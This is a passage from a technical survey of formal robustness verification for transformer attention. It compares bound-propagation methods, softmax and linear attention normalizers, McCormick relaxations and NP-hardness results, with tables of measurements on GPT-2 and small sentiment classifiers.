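| With residual connection, ε = 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | not reported | 33.7 |
| With residual connection, ε = 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | not reported | 16.3 |

On the four-key blocks, Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, and branch-and-bound took 268 to 395 seconds. These comparisons are small, with 24 cases in each of the first two rows. Branch-and-bound found no counterexamples in these comparisons, and every case it failed to prove ended without an answer. α-CROWN did better on the residual block at the smaller perturbation, where optimizing the slopes elsewhere in the network helped more than an exact softmax step.

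Loose softmax bounds therefore cause many proofs to fail. But Vertex-CROWN recovered those proofs without changing the network, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own claim that softmax attention is why transformers are harder to verify. If the exponential itself were the obstacle, a better treatment of the same softmax could not have helped this much.

*Vertex-Softmax* also lets us estimate how much slack the softmax causes when a verifier already uses a good relaxation. On synthetic attention heads, it compared the exact solution with the logarithm-based bounds of Wei and colleagues, measuring the gap between the proven lower bound on the margin and the lowest margin an attack could find. The exact solution reduced the average gap from 0.525 to 0.456 with four keys, and from 0.677 to 0.543 with 128 keys. Removing all the slack at the softmax step thus closed 13 to 20 per cent of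 the gap. The rest came from other parts of the verifier, or from worse inputs that the attack missed.

Tiny examples also suggest that the softmax causes only part of the difficulty. In a head with one query, computing the softmax step exactly improved the bound by 0.048 and left a gap of 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the bounds on the values. When a ReLU layer followed the attention, relaxing that layer caused the entire remaining gap of 0.625.

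### Measurements on GPT-2

The networks in these tests were small, and most had a single attention layer. Ataei tested each head separately in a trained language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Five short prompts, each with the query at the fifth token, gave 720 cases for each perturbation size. Each token vector that the head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The task was to bound how far the head's output could move along the direction of its original output.

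Ataei compared CROWN and α-CROWN with a conic certificate, a bound from one optimization problem that covers the whole attention head. This problem includes a matrix that represents all pairwise products of token changes and attention weights. The certificate can therefore account for which weights and values occur together, while CROWN bounds each operation separately. A convex constraint bounds the exponential exactly from below, and a chord bounds it from above.

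The table gives the median relative gap, which is the distance between the bound and the true worst case, divided by the range over which the output can move. A gap of 0.02 means the bound overshoots by 2 per cent of that range. Ataei used the exact method to find the worst case when the query was fixed, and took the worst input that an extensive local search could find when the query varied.

| Query | Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
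|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

With a fixed query, CROWN is fairly accurate at these perturbations, even though the head contains a full softmax. Letting the query vary increases CROWN's gap about ninefold at a perturbation of 0.2 per cent and nineteenfold at 1 per cent. Part of this increase occurs because the scores can now move more than twice as far. But enlarging the perturbation by a factor of 2.5 while keeping the query fixed increases the gap by a factor of only about 2.7. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the products of query and key.

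The software that Ataei used already included the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, so CROWN's bounds were not out of date. Raising the number of optimization steps for α-CROWN from 20 to 500 changed the median ratio between its gap and the conic certificate's by less than 0.1 per cent. The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases, but it took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN.

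The exponential still contributes to the conic certificate's error. The chord above it leaves some slack, and the size of the gap has a rank correlation of 0.93 with this slack when it is weighted by how much each key's value can raise the output. GPT-2's attention is also very sensitive. At a perturbation of 1 per cent, the certified range for at least one key's normalized weight spans a factor of about 14 in the median case. A trained linear model with flatter weights might have narrower ranges, but Ataei did not test one.

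### The cost of bounding each operation separately

Ataei also explains why CROWN stays loose even with good bounds for the softmax. On a disc of radius 1, for example, the maximum of x² + y² is 1. But a straight line that stays above x² from −1 to 1 must be at least 1 at x = 0, and the same is true for y². Bounding the two squares separately therefore gives at least 2, whatever slopes are chosen, although x² and y² can't both be 1 at the same point of the disc. The problem gets worse as the number of operations grows. In GPT-2, layer normalization, which rescales each token vector, computes a variance over 768 coordinates. Over a ball, separate bounds overestimate the curved part of that variance by a factor of 767.

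To measure the effect in a trained network, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 layer and followed the change into a head of the next layer. Ataei then subtracted the linear approximation of the change and used CROWN to bound the curved part that remained. In 132 cases, the theory predicted that CROWN would overestimate this part by a median factor of about 140. At perturbations of up to 0.1 per cent, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum of the separate contributions.

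Ataei then broke the predicted sum down by operation. With the softmax counted as one operation, 79 to 92 per cent of the sum came from the activation functions in the feed-forward network and the products of attention weights and values. The remaining 8 to 21 per cent came from the softmax, layer normalization and the products of queries and keys together. Splitting the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products increased the total by up to a third, so how a verifier handles the softmax does matter. These figures cover only the curved part of the change, in one small model. But a transformer with linear attention still has both of the largest sources of slack, because it keeps the feed-forward networks and still multiplies weights by values.

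## The division by the normalizer

Linear attention removes the exponential of the score, but a normalized head still divides by the sum of its weights. The numerator and the normalizer change together as the input changes, because every weight in the numerator is also a term of the normalizer. A verifier that ignores this dependence computes bounds that no real input can reach.

### A reciprocal, then a product

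Shi and colleagues bounded a product xy between two planes and looked for similar planes for a quotient x/y. For a product, checking the four corners of the range of x and y is enough to show that a plane stays on one side of the surface. For a quotient, a plane that passes this check can still cross the surface between the corners, which makes a simple formula for the planes harder to find. They therefore bounded the reciprocal 1/y with straight lines and then bounded the product of x and that reciprocal.

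If the normalizer y lies between l and u, with l above zero, the lines are

1/y ≤ 1/l + 1/u − y/(l·u)

1/y ≥ 2/t − y/t²

The upper line joins the endpoints of the curve, and the lower line touches the curve at y = t. Shi and colleagues set t to the midpoint of the range. Wei and colleagues, in their review of such bounds, set t to the larger of √(l·u), which makes the two lines parallel, and u/2. If t were below u/2, the lower line would become negative before y reached u.

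If two keys have weights w_1 and w_2 that each lie between 1 and 3, the normalized weight of the first key, w_1/(w_1 + w_2), ranges from 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 to 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. Interval arithmetic puts the normalizer between 2 and 6 and its reciprocal between 1/6 and 1/2. Multiplying by w_1 then gives a range from 1/6 to 3/2. The upper end uses w_1 = 3 in the numerator but w_1 = 1 in the normalizer.

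Linear bounds keep part of the link between the numerator and the normalizer. In the example, the lines and planes of Shi and colleagues give a range from 1/4 to 4/3. The lower end is exact because the lower line happens to touch the curve at 4, the normalizer's value in the worst case. The upper end is still above 1, the maximum for a normalized weight.

A verifier can avoid this loss by treating the quotient as a whole. Dividing the numerator and normalizer of w_1/(w_1 + w_2) by w_1 gives 1/(1 + w_2/w_1). Since w_2/w_1 lies between 1/3 and 3, the range is exactly 1/4 to 3/4. In a hand proof about linear attention, Troxell and colleagues use the same step to show that if one key's weight is always at least ρ times the sum of the others, its normalized weight is at least ρ/(1 + ρ). For more keys and arbitrary values, the sorting method of *Vertex-Softmax* gives the exact range.

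Tests on softmax attention suggest that using linear bounds at every step can reduce the share of images certified. On the largest digit classifier of Wei and colleagues, with each pixel allowed to change by 4/256, such bounds certified 42.0 per cent of the images. Their curved bounds for the same decomposition of softmax, made linear only at the end, certified 65.0 per cent.

### When the normalizer can reach zero

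The bounds on the reciprocal require a positive lower bound on the normalizer. Every exponential in softmax attention is positive, but a linear lower bound on it may not be. The tangent to eˣ at x = d is positive at the left end l of the score's range only if d is less than l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore set d to the midpoint of the range or to l + 0.99, whichever is smaller. If a score can vary by more than about 2, d is l + 0.99, and the tangent's value at l is only 2.7 per cent of the true exponential. The normalizer's lower bound is then still positive, but it may be far too low.

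With ReLU features, the normalizer can be zero. In the earlier example, the query (1, −1) has the features (1, 0). If an attacker can lower the query's first coordinate to zero, both features become zero, every weight is zero, and the head has to compute 0/0. With 64 features and many keys, a trained model may never come near this point, but the verifier has to prove that it doesn't.

Bounding the features one at a time can make that proof fail. Suppose a single key has the features (1, 1) and the query is (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t), with t between −1 and 1. The normalizer is max(0, 0.5 + t) + max(0, 0.5 − t), which always lies between 1 and 1.5. But interval arithmetic bounds each term separately between 0 and 1.5, so it gives the sum a range from 0 to 3, and the reciprocal has no upper bound. CROWN avoids this by using the lines 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t as lower bounds for the two ReLUs. These lines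 add up to 1, so the normalizer is at least 1.

Troxell and colleagues built test networks around a similar pattern, with pairs of ReLUs that can each be zero but never both at once. The networks contain no attention but test whether a verifier can use the link between two features. Of five current verifiers, one proved all 14 networks robust, another proved 13, and two others proved six and two within ten minutes per network. The fifth could not process the networks. In their linear attention tests, Troxell and colleagues simply require a feature map that keeps the normalizer positive.

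Other feature maps make it easier to find a positive lower bound on the normalizer. With elu(x) + 1, every feature is positive, so its minimum over a bounded range is also positive. The degree-two Taylor polynomial gives weights of at least 1/2, so the normalizer for N keys is at least N/2. A verifier can use this bound only if it treats each weight as a single function of the score, because the map's individual features can be negative and summing separate bounds on their products may give a negative lower bound.

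Implementations usually add a small constant δ to the normalizer to prevent division by zero when the model runs, but this does little to make separate bounds useful. Suppose δ is one millionth and the verifier's range for the normalizer is 0 to 3, as in the interval example. The upper line for the reciprocal then runs from a million down to about 1/3. Where the true normalizer is 1, its reciprocal is also 1, but the line gives about 667,000, which is a valid bound but far too loose to use.

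Much of this looseness comes from the split into a reciprocal and a product. The head's output with the constant is

Σ_j w_j v_j / (Σ_j w_j + δ)

which is the output of an ordinary head with one extra key of fixed weight δ and value 0. The sorting method therefore still gives the exact range for a box of weights, and the output can't go beyond the smallest and largest of the values and zero. The constant does leave a genuine sensitivity, however. With one key, as the weight falls from 0.0001 to 0, the output falls from 99 per cent of the value to nothing. No verifier can prove such a head stable in that region, because it isn't.

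### The shared query in softmax attention

Exact bounds for a box of weights still ignore the fact that all the weights in a head come from the same query. Softmax attention has an advantage here. The ratio of the weights of two keys is

exp(q·k_2) / exp(q·k_1) = exp(q·(k_2 − k_1))

so whatever the query contributes equally to both scores cancels. In linear attention, the ratio is (φ(q)·φ(k_2)) / (φ(q)·φ(k_1)), a quotient of two products that both contain the query.

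If a head has a one-dimensional query q between 1 and 2, two keys that both equal 1, and the identity as its feature map, then both weights equal q before normalization, and each key always gets exactly half the weight. Interval bounds keep only the range of each weight, 1 to 2, which allows normalized weights from 1/3 to 2/3. Even an exact method can't narrow this range if it starts from those intervals. When a verifier computes the quotient as a reciprocal followed by a product, intervals give a wider range, 1/4 to 1, and the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues give 0.44 to 0.75.

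For softmax, Wei and colleagues write the normalized weight of the first key in terms of score differences:

1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠1) exp(s_j − s_1))

In the example, linear propagation finds that the difference between the scores is q − q = 0, so the weight is exactly 1/2. The form also keeps the numerator constant, so the verifier needs a reciprocal but no product afterwards. The denominator is never below 1, so it can't come near zero.

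The advantage depends on how the verifier bounds the score differences. If it bounds the two scores separately, each lies between 1 and 2, their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the weight can range from 0.27 to 0.73. This range is slightly wider than the one for linear attention. Wei and colleagues note that subtracting separate score bounds is always valid, but tighter bounds on the differences may be available.

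Some of the advantage remains when the keys vary as well. If both keys lie between 0.95 and 1.05, linear bounds put the difference between the scores between -0.2 and 0.2, which gives the exact softmax range of 0.45 to 0.55. The true range for linear attention is narrower, 0.475 to 0.525, because the query cancels from k_1/(k_1 + k_2). But a standard verifier that works from separate weight intervals gets 0.31 to 0.69, which is nearly four times as wide as the softmax range.

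### Multiplying the normalizer out

There is a good reply to this: a proof of robustness needs only the sign of the margin, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign. Suppose a classifier consists of one attention head and a linear readout at one position. Let a_j be the contribution of key j's value to the margin and c a constant. The margin is then

μ = c + Σ_j w_j a_j / Σ_j w_j

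If the normalizer is positive, μ is positive exactly when

Σ_j w_j (a_j + c) > 0

The division has disappeared without any approximation. In the example with weights between 1 and 3, the verifier can show that the first key gets more than 0.24 of the weight by showing that 0.76·w_1 − 0.24·w_2 is positive. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04, which is exact because each weight now occurs only once.

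Multiplying out also recovers the fact that the weights depend on the same query. In the example where both weights equal q, showing that a key gets more than 0.49 of the weight means showing that 0.51q − 0.49q = 0.02q is positive, which it is for every q from 1 to 2. For a single head, the normalizer therefore need not put linear attention at a disadvantage. It doesn't give linear attention an advantage over softmax either, since the softmax normalizer can be multiplied out in the same way, as in Ataei's exact method. The only remaining difference is that softmax leaves exponentials of scores where linear attention leaves feature products.

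Most transformers have a residual connection, which adds the token's old vector to the attention layer's output. This makes the constant c a function of the input, so multiplying through by the normalizer produces a new product, c(x)·Σ_j w_j.

Several heads make the problem worse, because each has its own normalizer. Write n_h for the numerator of head h and D_h for its normalizer. With two heads, the margin c + n_1/D_1 + n_2/D_2 is positive exactly when

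c·D_1·D_2 + n_1·D_2 + n_2·D_1 > 0

With H heads, every term contains H factors. Suppose the feature map is the degree-two Taylor polynomial and the queries, keys and values are linear in the token vectors. Each normalizer then has degree 4 and each numerator degree 5, so the expression for H heads has degree 4H + 1, which is 5 for one head and 49 for the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small. For 20 tokens, a product of 12 normalizers expands to 20¹² terms, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A classifier that averages its output over positions has the same problem even with a single head, because each position has a different query and therefore a different normalizer.

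A verifier can avoid the high degree by proving a lower bound for each head separately and adding the bounds. This is sound, but the sum can fall below the true minimum because the heads may reach their minima at different inputs. Alternatively, the verifier can introduce a variable o_h for each head's output and require o_h·D_h = n_h. This equation is exact and its degree stays low, but it multiplies two unknowns. A verifier that has to relax this product is again approximating the division.

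Further layers are less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least at first. A ReLU with bias b satisfies

max(0, n/D + b) = max(0, n + b·D) / D

for any positive D. A feed-forward ReLU network can therefore follow a single head and still leave one common denominator to multiply out at the end. This fails for the curved activation function in GPT-2.

The next attention layer is harder because it combines tokens whose vectors have different denominators. With a ReLU feature map, a positive denominator can move outside the map, since φ(k/D) = φ(k)/D. The query's denominator then cancels between the numerator and the new normalizer, but the keys' denominators remain. For a sequence of 20 tokens, clearing them means multiplying by all 20 old normalizers, each a sum of 20 feature products. With elu(x) + 1 or an exponential map, the old normalizer can end up inside an exponential, where multiplication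 can't remove it.

### Replacing the normalizer with RMSNorm or GroupNorm

Many recent linear-attention layers have no normalizer. They compute only the weighted sum of the values and then rescale it with a normalization layer, usually RMSNorm or GroupNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector o of length d by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(o)_i = g_i·o_i / √((o_1² + … + o_d²)/d + δ)

where the g_i are learned constants and δ is again small. GroupNorm splits the vector into groups, often one for each head, and in each group it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

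If the rescaling applies to each head separately, the old normalizer is nearly redundant. Dividing n by a positive number D also divides its root mean square by D, so RMSNorm(n/D) equals RMSNorm(n), apart from the effect of δ. The same holds for GroupNorm. A designer can drop the normalizer without changing the function much, and a verifier may leave it out of the calculation even if the designer kept it.

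Replacing the normalizer with RMSNorm still leaves a division in the head, and the new denominator is harder to bound. The normalizer is a sum of weights, whereas the root mean square requires squaring each coordinate, summing, and taking a square root and then a reciprocal. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately also ignores the dependence between them, as it did with the normalizer. If a vector has two coordinates that each lie between 1 and 3, RMSNorm with g_i = 1 and δ = 0 maps the first to a value between 0.45 and 1.34. Separate bounds give a range of 1/3 to 3, which is about three times as wide. For the quotient w_1/(w_1 + w_2) with the same ranges, the factor is 2.7.

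Numbers near zero cause more trouble when RMSNorm replaces the normalizer. With nonnegative weights and a positive normalizer, a head's output is a weighted average of its values, however small the normalizer becomes. Without the normalizer, the output can pass through zero, and RMSNorm magnifies outputs close to zero. If δ is negligible, a tiny change that flips the sign of every coordinate reverses the normalized vector.

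Shi and colleagues encountered the same kind of denominator in layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. The original transformer design has one such step after the word vectors and two more in every layer. When a coordinate's difference from the mean can be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the upper bound on the output becomes very large.

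They therefore removed the division by the standard deviation, kept the subtraction of the mean and trained the networks from scratch. They left the softmax and its normalizer in place. The table shows the effect on one-layer sentiment classifiers for two sets of reviews, Yelp and SST, when one word vector can move within a ball. The certified radius is the average radius of the largest ball for which the proof succeeds. The next column gives an upper limit on it, the average distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction.

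| Data and layer normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the prediction | Radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, without the division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| SST, standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| SST, without the division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 | 69% |

The radii alone understate the improvement, because the nearest word that changes the prediction is much farther away in the standard networks. This is probably because the normalization after the word vectors cancels their scale and allows them to be longer. Removing the division increased the radius, as a share of the distance to that word, by a factor of more than 300 on Yelp. With two layers, the share rose from 0.016 to 14 per cent on Yelp. These averages come from only ten sentences per dataset, but the differences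 are so large that the small sample hardly matters.

All these networks kept the softmax normalizer, so dividing by a sum of positive weights was compatible with useful bounds, whereas dividing by a standard deviation made the bounds almost useless. Replacing the normalizer with RMSNorm or GroupNorm therefore looks counterproductive for this kind of verifier. Later methods may bound the root mean square better, but Ataei's analysis of layer normalization in GPT-2 suggests the same weakness.

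One could follow Shi and colleagues and leave out the new division as well. Their networks still had softmax weights that sum to 1, which kept each head's output within the range of its values. Without a normalizer or a normalization layer, a linear head's output has no such limit and can grow with the number of tokens. If the features are polynomial, the output is a polynomial in the token vectors, so the verifier has only products left to bound in the head.

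## The products of features

Like softmax attention, linear attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. If the feature map produces more features than the key has coordinates, the number of multiplications increases.

### The McCormick envelope

Suppose a verifier knows that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are both nonnegative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a plane that stays below xy. The other three pairs of differences give one more plane below and two above:

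xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

The four planes form the McCormick envelope, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single product over a box.

The largest error of the McCormick relaxation of a product xy is w_x·w_y/4, where w_x and w_y are the widths of the ranges of x and y. Let s and t be the positions of x and y within their ranges, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first lower plane lies st·w_x·w_y below the true product, and the second lies (1 − s)(1 − t)·w_x·w_y below it. Only the smaller error matters, because the verifier can use whichever plane is higher. Since s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) never exceed 1/4, the product of the two errors never exceeds (w_x·w_y)²/16, so the smaller error never exceeds w_x·w_y/4. Both errors equal that amount when x and y are at the midpoints of their ranges. The same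 argument works for the two upper planes.

CROWN and similar methods can pass on only one lower plane and one upper plane. Shi and colleagues always take the first and third planes in the list. Each is exact along two edges of the box, but its error at the opposite corner is w_x·w_y. A different plane can reduce the error at that corner, but every valid plane has an error of at least w_x·w_y/4 at the centre. Ataei proves this for any method that bounds one operation at a time. If a plane stays below xy at the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y), its value at the centre is at most the average of the two corner products. That average is w_x·w_y/4 less than the true product at the centre.

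### From features to weights to outputs

Suppose a query and a key have 64 features each, and every feature lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At the centre, each feature product has an error of 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.01, so the errors add up to 0.64 for the weight. The weight is 64 at the centre and can range from 51.84 to 77.44.

The head then multiplies this weight by a value, which also lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight's range has a width of 25.6, so this product adds an error of 25.6 × 0.2 / 4 = 1.28. With the 0.64 carried over from the weight, the lower bound on the weighted value is 1.92 too low at the centre, or 3 per cent of the true value of 64. The second stage adds twice as much error as the first because the weight already combines the variation of the query with that of the key.

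Doubling the width of every range quadruples the error, to 12 per cent. Products therefore add fairly little error when perturbations are small, but they become a problem as ranges widen from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues trained Yelp classifiers without the division in layer normalization. The average certified radius fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three, while the distance to the nearest word that changed the prediction stayed at about 1.0 to 1.1. These networks also contain exponentials and reciprocals, so the products are only part of the cause.

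Linear attention has a smaller error in the weight, 1 per cent compared with about 8 per cent in a softmax head with the same numbers. In the softmax head, dividing by √64 reduces an error of 0.64 in the sum to 0.08 in the score, which the exponential turns into the error of about 8 per cent. The smaller error is another benefit of flat weights, since the linear weight changes by a factor of only 1.5 across the whole box, while the softmax weight changes by a factor of about 25.

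### Choosing better planes

The planes of Shi and colleagues minimize the average error over the box, but a proof depends on the error at the input with the lowest margin, which may be far from average. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the verifier adjust the planes to the property being proved.

They tried two families of planes. The first comes from a curved lower bound on xy, chosen to be convex so that each of its tangent planes is also a valid lower bound. The second, simpler family consists of weighted averages of the two McCormick planes below xy, which are all valid lower bounds with the same average error as the original two. In both families, gradient descent picks the planes that raise the proven margin most. The upper bounds work the same way.

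Huang and colleagues tested both on small sentiment classifiers with four heads per layer, letting one word vector vary within a ball. The table gives the average certified radius.

| Network | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Averaged planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.468 |
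| SST, 2 layers | 0.329 | 0.335 | 0.336 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.279 |

Averaged planes gained 0.5 to 9 per cent here, and at most about 10 per cent with two other distance measures. Proving one case on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with averaged planes, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

The tangent planes never give a tighter lower bound than the averaged planes. If both ranges run from −1 to 1, the averaged lower planes are a(x + y) − 1 for a between −1 and 1, and the tangent planes are c(x + y) − 1 − c²/2 for c between −2 and 2. When c lies between −1 and 1, the tangent plane is the averaged plane with the same slope, lowered by c²/2. Steeper tangent planes also lie at or below one of the averaged planes everywhere on the box.

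*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* derives the averaged planes differently. The higher of two lower planes L_1 and L_2 is L_1 + max(0, L_2 − L_1), which contains a ReLU. A verifier can replace this ReLU with a line of slope a between 0 and 1, as CROWN does for an ordinary neuron, which gives a weighted average of the two planes. One version of the method optimizes the slopes. A faster version uses the range of the planes' difference to choose one of them. Over the full box this range is symmetric around zero, so it can distinguish between the planes only when the verifier has ruled out part of the box.

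The experiments covered ten models with 140 tasks each. With one layer, both versions did about as well as the fixed planes or slightly better. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the fast version and up to 3.6 times with the optimized one. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. These figures are maximums, whereas Huang and colleagues report averages, so the results don't conflict. Both groups found that the advantage grows with depth.

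The optimized version was also slow, averaging 974 seconds per task on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 for the fixed planes and 13 for the fast version. In one case that the fixed planes failed to prove, the margin became positive after about 800 optimization steps.

All these tests used softmax attention. The planes also apply to feature products, so a verifier for linear attention could use them, but they are already available for softmax. They don't change the error at the centre of each box. Reducing that error requires splitting the box or relaxing several products jointly, as Ataei's conic certificate does. Halving the range of one query feature halves the error of every product that contains it, but halving the ranges of all 64 query features creates 2⁶⁴ boxes.

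### Hardness without the softmax

Ataei proved NP-hardness for a softmax head with two tokens in boxes and a varying query, and the problem remains NP-hard even when the values are constant. The difficulty therefore does not come only from the choice of relaxation.

The proof starts from the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. One can construct a matrix Q from the edges such that the largest value of uᵀQu′, with every entry of u and u′ equal to −1 or 1, is four times the maximum cut. Ataei lets the query token carry u and the other token carry u′, and makes the score between them proportional to uᵀQu′. The head's output increases with this score, so computing the worst case would also give the maximum cut.

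Approximating the worst case is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound it to within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, even if the score varies over an interval of length at most 2.

Ataei's theorem concerns softmax, but the argument doesn't need the exponential. A small construction carries it over to linear attention with ReLU features. Let Q have d rows, and scale it so that every entry of z = Qu′ stays between −1 and 1. For each row i, the query gets the two features 1 + u_i and 1 − u_i, and the varying key gets 1 + z_i and 1 − z_i. None of these is ever negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the inner product, the linear terms cancel:

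(1 + u_i)(1 + z_i) + (1 − u_i)(1 − z_i) = 2 + 2u_i z_i

Summing over all rows gives the varying key a weight of 2d + 2uᵀQu′. The query token also has a key of its own. If all the features of that key are 1, its weight is the sum of (1 + u_i) + (1 − u_i), which is 2d for every u. With a value of 0 for the query token and 1 for the other token, the head's output is

(2d + 2uᵀQu′) / (4d + 2uᵀQu′)

The output increases strictly with uᵀQu′, which reaches its maximum over the box at a point where every entry of u and u′ is −1 or 1. Deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is therefore NP-hard. The same query, key and value matrices can work for both tokens, because u, u′ and the constants can occupy separate coordinates of the token vectors.

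Other feature maps have the same problem. With elu(x) + 1, the same inputs give features 2 ± u_i and 2 ± z_i, and the linear terms cancel again. The degree-two Taylor polynomial needs no special features, since its weight increases with the score when the score is above −1.

NP-hardness describes the worst instances. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet verifiers handle many networks of moderate size. Still, the result means that removing the exponential cannot make attention easy to verify in general.

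### Where the problem becomes easy

Ataei identifies two settings in which the exact worst case of a softmax head can be computed in polynomial time. In one, the query is fixed and the problem splits into a separate term for each token. Each term is easy to maximize because the score is a linear function of its token.

With ReLU features, this case becomes hard. The sum still splits by token, but a single term can already be NP-hard to maximize. Suppose the fixed query has all its features equal to 1, and the varying key consists of the entries of z followed by those of −z, again with z = Qu′. The ReLU keeps the positive entries, so the key's weight is

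|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_d|

This equals uᵀQu′ when each u_i matches the sign of z_i, so its maximum over u′ is again four times the maximum cut (times any factor used to scale Q). If the varying key has a value of 1, and a second key has a fixed positive weight and a value of 0, the output increases with this sum. The problem is therefore NP-hard even though the query is fixed and only one token varies. In this case, ReLU linear attention is harder to verify exactly than softmax attention. The Taylor polynomial avoids this difficulty because its weight depends on the key only through the score.

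The second easy case is a list of allowed substitutions, such as a word and its synonyms. The verifier tries each candidate for the query. For each one, it can again treat the other tokens separately and take the best candidate from each list. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates per word has 10²⁰ versions, but the verifier needs to compute only about 2,000 weights. The method works equally well for linear attention with a positive normalizer, since the verifier can compute every weight directly. However, the method covers only one head that reads the listed tokens directly. In the next layer, each token vector depends on the choices for all the words, so the lists no longer give its possible values.

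The hardness proofs rely on the inputs ranging over boxes. Ataei's softmax problem can be solved in polynomial time for two tokens in balls centred on zero, with fixed values. Its complexity over balls is still open when there are more keys or the values vary.

### How many products a head contains

Linear attention can reduce the number of products by using the associative order, φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV), instead of the parallel order, (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V. With n tokens, r features and values of d numbers, the counts are

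parallel: n²r + n²d

associative: 2nrd + nr

The last term in the associative count is the number of products needed for the normalizer. The parallel order needs no products for the normalizer because it can add up the weights.

The table compares a sentence of 20 tokens with an image classifier's input of 197 tokens, one for each of the picture's 196 patches and one for the classification. Value vectors have 64 entries in every row of the table. In the Taylor rows, queries and keys have 16 entries each, which gives 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 features.

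| Feature map and order | Products, 197 tokens | Products, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 features, parallel | 4.97 million | 51,000 |
| 64 features, associative | 1.63 million | 165,000 |
| Taylor, 273 features, associative | 6.94 million | 704,000 |
| Taylor, parallel, from the score | 3.14 million | 32,000 |

With 64 features, the associative order cuts the number of products by two thirds on the image but more than triples it on the sentence. The break-even point is about 64 tokens, or about 128 when each token can attend only to earlier ones. The Taylor map needs fewer products in parallel order at both lengths, because the verifier can compute the 16-number score and square it instead of multiplying 273 pairs of features. A softmax head also computes the score this way before applying the exponential, so the associative order gives the verifier no advantage here.

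These counts assume that every token varies. When an attacker can change only one token, most products in the first layer have a constant factor, so a linear bound represents them exactly. For the image, 12,672 products still have two varying factors in parallel order and 8,256 in associative order. For the sentence, the counts are 1,344 and 8,256. The full counts apply from the second layer on because the first attention layer spreads the change to every position, as Huang and colleagues point out.

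Fewer products also don't necessarily give tighter bounds. In the earlier example with features and a value between 0.9 and 1.1, the associative order first multiplies each key feature by the value, with an error of 0.01 at the centre. The result ranges from 0.81 to 1.21, so multiplying it by a query feature adds an error of 0.4 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.02. Over 64 features, the two errors add up to 1.92, the same as in the parallel order. With many keys, the associative order has fewer products to relax, but one factor in each is a sum over all the keys, which has a wider range. For long inputs in which most tokens vary, the associative order still reduces computation and the number of variables for a solver.

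### Polynomials of growing degree

A linear attention head with no normalizer and the identity as its feature map computes a cubic polynomial in the token vectors, because each term (q_i·k_j)v_j multiplies three linear functions of those vectors. A verifier can bound this polynomial without handling exponentials or divisions, which makes this the simplest form of attention to verify.

Stacking layers removes this simplicity. The second layer multiplies three polynomials of degree 3, so its output can have degree 9, and after L layers the degree can reach 3^L. Residual connections add lower-degree terms but don't change the maximum degree. The degree can reach 729 with six layers, and would reach 531,441 with the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. ReLUs in the feed-forward networks or the feature map split the input space into regions, each with its own polynomial. A degree-two Taylor map without a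 normalizer multiplies the degree by 5 per layer instead of 3.

The polynomial is impractical to write out when its degree is high. If one token vector of 64 numbers varies, a cubic polynomial has up to 47,905 coefficients and a polynomial of degree 9 has up to about 97 billion. As with the normalizer, adding variables for each layer's output keeps the degree low, but the verifier then has to relax each product again.

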